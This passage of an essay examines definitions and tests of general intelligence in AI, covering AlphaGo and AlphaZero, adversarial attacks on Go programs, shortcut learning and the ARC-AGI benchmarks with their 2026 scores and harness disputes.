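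Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar distinction without Turing machines. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a falcon would drown in the sea and a whale cannot fly, but people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales in machines of their own design. Evolution can't have given us special instincts for designing such machines, because our ancestors rarely built anything more complicated than a spear. People can't learn to do everything that is physically possible, so their intelligence is not universal, but it is far more general than Deep Blue's.

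Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree, and they advise judging it by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. AlphaGo was narrow, like Deep Blue, but a variant of its learning algorithm broke records in chess. The same algorithm could learn Atari video games, though it still could not fetch milk from a shop.

They illustrate the difference with two people new to a town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to a shop she has never visited and plan around heavy traffic. This resembles Chollet's contrast between a table of stored responses and a system that can handle new situations.

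Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't turn this into a formal definition, because nobody has a mature theory of generality. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to measure generality, but the word "general" still has meaning. A general hospital can't treat every disease, but we still understand how it differs from an eye clinic.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even if generality comes in degrees, it is misleading to put every system on one scale, with Deep Blue near the bottom, people somewhere above it and superintelligence at the top. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's work on "savant systems", her term for AI that far exceeds people at some things and falls well short of them at others. Such systems might never pass through a roughly human-like stage, so anyone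 waiting for that stage as a warning of superintelligence could miss its approach.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and those of AI "strange intelligence". They expect AI to mix strengths and weaknesses even within a single domain, so a system might combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, and an otherwise very accurate classifier will give it an absurd label.

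Some critics take these mistakes as proof that the classifier never understood its categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the alterations change real features of the data. Classifiers respond to these features consistently, even though people can't see them. People also fail systematically, as with optical illusions, and nobody treats those failures as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre error does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is not proof of general intelligence.

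This is a fair warning about relying on a single test, but many strange failures should still count against a system. If it failed at most new tasks, calling its intelligence merely unfamiliar would not excuse those failures.

They object to a single scale because nobody has a neutral way to list all possible goals and environments and decide how much each one matters. For any scoring scheme, someone can devise another that is about as plausible but gives a very different answer, as happened with the rival weightings of GPT-5's scores.

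Even so, some comparisons come out the same on any sensible weighting of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. They also acknowledge that how much information a single score loses depends on how closely different abilities correlate. Judging by Hernández-Orallo's results, abilities seem to correlate fairly well among language models. A single score may therefore be a reasonable summary when comparing two language models, but a poor one when comparing a language model with a person.

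### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would keep the word "general" as a matter of degree, but Goldfeder and colleagues want a different goal for AI research. They argue that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that the existing definitions of AGI all fail at least one of these requirements:

- They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment.
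- They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent, because it claims generality but uses people as the standard. They say the same of Chollet's, since he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".
- They say that nobody could assess OpenAI's definition, because the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

These verdicts are sometimes too quick. Legg and Hutter proposed a measure, which can rank systems even if none could ever get a top score. The charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" must mean universal. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their argument is semantic, and reply that the name of a field's goal affects what researchers build. If people are the model of generality, researchers may aim to imitate them and neglect useful things that people can't do. This is a reasonable worry about checklists of human abilities.

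Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as an alternative. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It need not have these abilities from the start, and they measure progress by how fast it acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's. Like him, they emphasize learning, but they drop the claim that the result is general.

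Such a system would seem to be general in the ordinary sense, since it could learn to beat people at anything they do, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues also say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. The two claims are compatible if SAI is a general way of learning that produces many narrow specialists, as AlphaGo's algorithm could produce one program for Go and another for chess.

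Goldfeder and colleagues defend specialization with an argument about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made major progress by concentrating on one problem. But this argument holds only if work on one task does not help with others. They acknowledge that it often does when the tasks have a common structure, though training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at some of them. They also accept that one system might match the specialists if it had specialized parts. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network.

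SAI also has trouble meeting its proponents' requirement that a goal be possible to assess. They leave open what makes a task useful, suggesting economic value or social agreement as possible standards. Nobody could test whether a system can learn *every* human task, so evaluators would have to choose a sample of new ones, which raises much the same problem as OpenAI's growing list.

Speed of learning is ambiguous too. OpenAI Five played many games of Dota 2 at once, so it learned quickly in terms of hours even though it needed an enormous amount of practice. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency as well as speed, but also approve of systems that surpass people through self-play and large-scale simulation. Anyone using their measure would have to specify whether speed is measured in hours, examples or computing power, because the choice could change which system ranks first.

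Much of the quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Commenters on LessWrong's *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noted that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, and one thought this would meet most people's definition of AGI. Fortune (2026) reported in January, a month after the exchange on X, that Hassabis considered then-current AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and that LeCun did not think language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

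They also seem to be looking for similar abilities. LeCun called adaptability "the hallmark of true intelligence" at a summit in India, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Vinyals thought they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

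## Narrow systems that found patterns nobody expected

If general intelligence is just the ability to find unanticipated patterns, some narrow systems already have it. The standard examples are programs from before 2025 that could each do only one kind of task but produced results that surprised experts in the field.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that the program's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, and almost all of them said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. According to Google DeepMind (2026), some professionals at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred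 moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

AlphaGo had learned a great deal from people. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* (2026), one neural network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in strong players' games. The program then played millions of games against itself, and a second network learned from these to predict the winner. During a match, the first network suggested promising moves, and a search used the second to help judge the positions they led to.

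AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. The move therefore went against the human games AlphaGo was trained on, and it also surprised experts and AlphaGo's designers. But the designers had supplied the board, the rules and the definition of a win.

Lee also found a move that AlphaGo rated at 1 in 10,000, his 78th in the fourth game, which was the only game he won. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’* (2026) that Hassabis nevertheless sees move 37 as a spark of creativity that is now helping to drive progress toward AGI. He may be right about the methods behind the move, but a brilliant move in Go is little evidence of what a program could do outside Go.

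### What AlphaZero taught the grandmasters

DeepMind then stopped training on human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and after three days beat an older version by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero learned chess the same way. In this self-play, a network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to choose a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won. The improved network plays the next games against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate.

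*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read off from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Those patterns were new to AlphaZero but familiar to any strong player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns that strong players did not know. Their method had four steps:

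1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the two, and treated each direction as a possible concept.
2. They showed examples of the concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version with fresh examples. They also required that the weaker version rarely chose the right moves beforehand, which ruled out 97.6% of the concepts.
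3. They discarded another 27.1% of those remaining because the concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.
4. They gave puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried a new set.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. This seemingly harmless advance weakens the king's defences enough for White to sacrifice a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle missed the idea.

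All four grandmasters improved. One went from 0 of 12 correct to 5 of 12, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

This is the best of the cases here because it tests whether people could learn something from the machine's patterns and use it elsewhere. But the study was small and had no comparison group, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. They also say that judging novelty is partly subjective, because a new idea in chess tends to resemble several old ones. The grandmasters found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves without help, so the concepts can't have been entirely foreign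 to them.

### Retinas and proteins

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex, using photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. In one group of patients, its age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age.

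Poplin and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously thought such factors were present, or measurable, in these photographs. The study did not test any doctors, though the common claim that they can't do the same is plausible. Nobody told the network what to look for in the eye, but the researchers had chosen sex as one of the things to predict and labelled the photographs accordingly.

Later results were less striking. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the 97% figure. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a varied group of clinic patients and got 80% on the same measure. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the pattern is probably real, but how well a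 network can use it seems to depend heavily on which patients' photographs it is given.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis and his colleagues won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Scientists already believed that the sequence largely determines the shape, so they expected a pattern, but they could not describe it well enough to predict most shapes. AlphaFold 2 was unlike the retinal network, which found a pattern where specialists had not expected one.

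The four systems surprised different people in different ways, but their designers had fixed much the same things in advance:

| System | What it learned from | What counted as success | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, then games against itself | Winning at Go | A legal move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Games against itself | Winning at chess | A legal move |
| Retinal networks | Photographs with labels | Matching the labels | A value for each risk factor |
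| AlphaFold 2 | Proteins of known shape | Matching the known shapes | A three-dimensional structure |

None of these systems could have chosen a different problem, or understood one if given it. Someone had already decided what a pattern would be useful for, and the system only had to find the pattern.

### Bad strategies that beat superhuman programs

Later Go programs show how limited such a system's knowledge can be, even within its own game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which learns much as AlphaZero does and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to human amateurs.

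The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Letting it search further ahead helped a little, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from records of the games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

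Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training. The program stopped losing to the original attack, but a modified attack won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, which was searching far enough ahead to be well above human level.
- Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in alternation for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 42% of games at the same depth of search.
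- They trained a program with a different kind of network, in case the original design was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an attack adapted to it.

The defences increased the resources an attack required, and each defended program learned to handle the attacks it was trained on. But a small change to a ring, such as a different arrangement of the stones inside it, could defeat a program that had learned to handle other rings. Human players find these changes subtle and the altered rings no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

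The comparison with people is not quite fair, because no human champion has faced an opponent that could practise against a frozen copy of the champion's brain. Such an opponent might find embarrassing weaknesses. But KataGo had a chance to learn from its defeats, and it learned much less from them than an amateur would. It can find patterns that generations of professionals missed and still overlook one that a beginner could learn from a short explanation.

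### Patterns that hold only in the training data

Image classifiers often fail for a related reason, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose nearly all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels stand on sand. A classifier can tell them apart very well using only the ground, but it will then get a cow on a beach wrong.

Shortcuts are awkward for the pattern-finding definition. Cows and grass really do tend to appear together in the photographs, and the designers probably did not foresee that the classifier would use this connection. The classifier is therefore flawed because it found an unanticipated pattern.

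In medicine it can be hard to tell a discovery from a shortcut. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained another model to predict sex from the retina. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from a different source. The model may have relied partly on cues specific to the original photographs, though a difference between the two groups of patients could also explain the drop.

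A network can also make accurate predictions for an uninteresting reason. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that can estimate a patient's age from the retina can guess blood pressure reasonably well without detecting any other sign of it. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) investigated this possibility in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, using retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar, and found that both age and sex affected the predictions. When Poplin and colleagues mapped which parts of each photograph influenced their network's predictions, the maps for body mass index were vague and sometimes highlighted the photograph's circular border. They thought the relevant information might be spread across the whole image, but a cue from the camera might produce similar maps.

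### Repairing the definition

The pattern-finding definition needs two additions. The pattern has to hold outside the data in which the system found it, which rules out using grass as a sign of cows. The kind of problem also has to be unfamiliar, or AlphaZero would count as generally intelligent. With both additions, a system would count as generally intelligent if it could find patterns that hold beyond the original data, in kinds of problem that neither it nor its designers had prepared for.

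Someone could instead keep the original definition and accept that AlphaZero has some general intelligence. The best argument for this is that the same learning method can master several games. But people have to supply the rules and restart the training for each game, and learning chess doesn't make the program any better at Go. The method also depends on conditions that most problems, such as diagnosing a puzzling patient, don't meet. Dean points out that Go has fixed rules, no element of chance and a single clear result.

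The repair fits ordinary judgments about the systems in the table. It also explains why their surprising discoveries did not convince most people that AGI had arrived. But it requires a way to tell when a problem is new.

### When is a problem new?

Whether two problems are the same depends on how we describe them. If KataGo's task is to win at Go, a large ring of stones is the same kind of problem as any other position, though KataGo plays it badly, but the ring may be a new kind of problem if the task is to judge whether a group of stones can survive. KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned a rule for judging groups that uses only nearby stones and fails when the group is large.

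Other descriptions of the problem produce absurd results. If the problem is "find the best move in this position", almost every turn is a new problem, and AlphaZero solves those routinely. If it is "win the game whose rules you have been given", then chess, Go and every board game yet to be invented are the same problem, and a machine that could learn any of them from a rulebook would never face anything new.

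We could call a problem new if it requires a different measure of success or form of answer from the ones the designers fixed. This test works well for the systems in the table, but not for systems with more flexible inputs and outputs. A language model always produces the next piece of text, so by this test it would meet no new problems even if it translated a poem in one conversation and designed a bridge in the next. People would never meet new problems either, because everything we do consists of turning signals from our senses into muscle movements.

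Description length gives a more promising answer because it makes newness a matter of degree. We can ask how much must be added to a solution of the old problem to solve the new one. Chess with an extra column would need a small addition, and checkers presumably a larger one. Chollet's generalization difficulty works roughly this way, but nobody can calculate it.

The Go results show another drawback. Two versions of the ring attack are almost the same problem for a person but quite different problems for KataGo, so we have to decide whose knowledge to use when judging whether a problem is new. If we use the machine's, a program with poor concepts will constantly meet new problems and get extra credit for solving easy ones. If we use ours, newness depends on which problems people find similar, and a machine with strange intelligence may group problems differently.

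So the repair doesn't provide a sharp line, but the clear cases don't need one. Only a very contrived description would make learning checkers from a rulebook the same problem as choosing a chess move. For less obvious cases, evaluators would learn more by changing a task gradually and recording where the system starts to fail and how much practice it needs to recover. They could enlarge the board, then alter one rule, then change the object of the game. KataGo might have trouble before any of these changes, since rearranging a few stones inside a ring was enough to beat versions of it that had already trained against rings.

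## Can the ability be tested? The ARC-AGI benchmarks

A test of whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems works only while the problems are unfamiliar, and once a test is well known, people build systems to pass it. This happened to IQ tests. Evans's ANALOGY program solved their geometric puzzles in the 1960s, and in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a fairly simple program that scored around the human average on several IQ tests. IQ tests reuse a limited number of question types, so a programmer can write a routine for each type and end up with a program that is useless for anything else.

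Chollet published his formula in 2019 with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, to make this kind of preparation harder. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and offers prize money for open-source systems that do well on them.

### One rule per puzzle

The puzzle below is invented and easier than most real ones. Each digit stands for a coloured square, with 0 for the background, 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The solver sees two grids, each before and after a change, and has to work out what the third grid should become.

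```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
before    after       before    after       before    after
3 3 0 0   3 3 0 0     3 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     6 0 0 3      ?
3 0 0 6   3 0 0 0     0 0 6 6   0 0 6 6     0 0 0 3
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 0 6 6   0 0 6 6     6 0 0 3
```

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the green shape, the shape furthest left or the largest shape. In the second example the green square, which is furthest left, disappears, so only "keep the largest shape" still fits. The answer is the green column with everything else erased. Real puzzles typically have two to six examples, on grids of up to 30 × 30 squares in ten colours. They are supposed to require only the basic assumptions about objects, space and number that Chollet thinks people are born with.

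The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and people take about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. ARC Prize says people can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. This means that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, so a typical person might still fail many.

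### How the puzzles became familiar

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first contest in 2020, solving about 20% of the private puzzles. Language models did worse for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet wrote in his announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), that o3 adapted to new tasks as no earlier GPT model had. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. By November 2026, the best scores were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

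*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, explains how developers can prepare a model even for puzzles that all have different rules. They ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After enough rounds they have millions of puzzles, and any private test puzzle will probably resemble some of them. Keeping the test secret prevents a model from memorizing its answers, but does not prevent contamination from training on similar puzzles.

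ARC's developers believe this has happened to both older versions, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. How much this helped is less clear, because knowing the colour code is not enough to solve a puzzle.

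### Small programs with good scores

Programs built only for these puzzles give a better idea of what preparation can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the technology company trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered versions of them. Its designers built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. Although the network can't hold a conversation or play chess, by the company's own figures it solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, close to o3's first score on the private ones.

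The Tiny Recursive Model, from 2025, is smaller still, with about seven million parameters. It repeatedly revises its draft answer, and it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

So a narrow program can do well on a test of generality, and Chollet's warning about inferring intelligence from skill applies to his own puzzles. But the preparation doesn't carry over very far. Cognizant's network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids and answers.

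CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is not trained on practice puzzles. It starts each puzzle with an untrained network and looks for the shortest description of the grids, much as in Solomonoff's theory. It solved about a fifth of the public evaluation puzzles, a result that contamination can't explain. But its designers built in assumptions suited to coloured grids, so it finds new patterns only in that format.

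### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, discover that it stops at a wall, and eventually notice that a level ends when the block reaches a certain place. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

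Designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from the others, using a rough version of the description-length test of novelty. They compared the length of one program that could play two games with the combined length of two separate programs. If the joint program was less than half as long, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game needed 400 lines of code on its own, a joint program of 300 lines would suggest that one game was a variation of the other. This test measures how new a game is compared with the rest of the collection, but not how new it is to a language model, because nobody can make the same comparison with everything in the model's training.

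ARC Prize published 25 of the games as demonstrations. It keeps another 110 private, which it designed to be harder than the public ones and different from them. Half of these form a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models over the internet, and the other half are for the contest.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The 486 participants tried 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted about seven and a half minutes. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that some of the people who tried each game solved it.

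### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who completed it and uses roughly the median number of moves as the human baseline. It then divides the baseline by the AI's number of moves and squares the result:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2$$

Suppose the human baseline is 10 moves:

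| Moves the AI takes | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| Does not finish | 0% |

The test stops an AI that takes more than five times as many moves as the human baseline, so a completed level always earns at least 4%. An AI can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but the bonus is capped so that one lucky level can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth. The final score is the average across all the games.

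A score of 25% can therefore mean that a model completed every level using twice as many moves as people, or that it played a few levels well and failed the rest. The squaring also makes low scores look worse than they would if ARC Prize counted completed levels.

Moves are a reasonable measure of experience in Chollet's sense, since each one gives the player information about the game. But the score doesn't account for computation between moves, so an AI can use any amount of computing power to predict what a key will do before pressing it. The score also doesn't account for anything the AI learned before the game began.

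### From half a percent to nearly 100

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the next two major models 0.43% and 0.18%. The scores then rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
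| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The Standard harness (the software around the model) keeps only the model's written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

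The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says only that results use either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, not its 62.7% with the Standard harness. The scores of 97% to 100% in October and November therefore probably come from the Provider Adapter too, and the same models might score much lower with the Standard harness.

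Headlines often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Many models that do well on the older puzzles fail at the games in ARC-AGI-3. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. In November Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55%. Some of this gap may come from the harness, but the gap also fits the suspicion that high scores on the older puzzles partly reflect practice with puzzles, because a general ability to work out new rules should have helped these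 models more with the games.

### Whether the standard test was fair

OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with how the official harness ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, which left only its past moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest part of a game's record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products to keep the reasoning and summarize old material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

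OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%. The baseline uses only people who completed a level, so those who gave up don't lower it. If the estimate is right, a score of 100% is far above typical human performance.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it tests all models the same way, without company-specific settings, to make the comparison fair. The two sides still disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated way of connecting to OpenAI's models. In September ARC Prize began publishing results for both harnesses, but it still thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard one.

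OpenAI has the better argument about what a low score means. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, but we would not conclude that she couldn't work out rules. The settings contain no hints about the games, and OpenAI's customers already use them. ARC Prize can reply that a model is allowed to write notes, and that deciding what is worth remembering is part of intelligence. This justifies keeping the Standard harness as a test of that skill, but a low score on it may only mean that the model takes poor notes.

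Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Most of the difference presumably came from how the Provider Adapter handles long histories rather than from preserved reasoning, since a model set to "none" should have little or no private reasoning to preserve.

### Harnesses that contain a strategy

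Some harnesses do far more than help a model remember. ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested the harnesses on other public games the researchers had not seen. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model write and run programs to search the record of its own moves. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways.

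*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that a hand-made harness works on games its makers know and fails on unfamiliar ones. The example doesn't fit that conclusion well, because TR87 is not one of the three games the paper says the researchers worked on. The example does show that a harness can raise a score from zero to nearly perfect in one game and have no effect in another. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grids and use the controls well enough to win TR87, so its score of zero there without the harness had some other cause.

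*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method. The harness makes a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the official test. ARC Prize has not verified the result. Zeng and colleagues also replayed any game that scored below 80, using a stronger setting or another model, and kept the better result.

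Zeng and colleagues gave the model a method much like the one scientists use, rather than a harness with tricks for particular games, and the model had to discover the rules of each game. Under Chollet's developer-aware standard, they deserve some of the credit for the method but none for discovering the rules.

A harness may also matter only temporarily. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best ideas would be built into the models, as step-by-step reasoning was when it went from a prompting technique to part of OpenAI's o1. In June, a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python, much like Duke's, won ARC Prize's first contest award for the new games (ARC Prize, 2026).

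### What Astra wrote down

The strongest evidence that Astra works out rules comes from its notes, several of which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. It also noted which point on the screen controlled each operation. For example, "rotate=(49,18)" meant that selecting that square would turn something. In another game, it kept track of the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

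Astra came up with this notation itself. The notation replaced thousands of coloured squares with a few objects and rules, so it is a short description in very nearly the sense of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. Other models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact. The earlier models that Zeng and colleagues tested wrote such descriptions because the harness required them to.

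In a separate experiment, Astra could also write programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat when it met the guards and one to predict how patrols moved. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

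Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average, when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would have to explore much more than people do. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

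But Astra cost much more per game than a human tester. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

### Discovery, practice or leaked games

These results have at least three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Astra may have discovered the rules of each game as it played. OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games, so that little was left to discover. Or its training data may have included the test games or descriptions of them.

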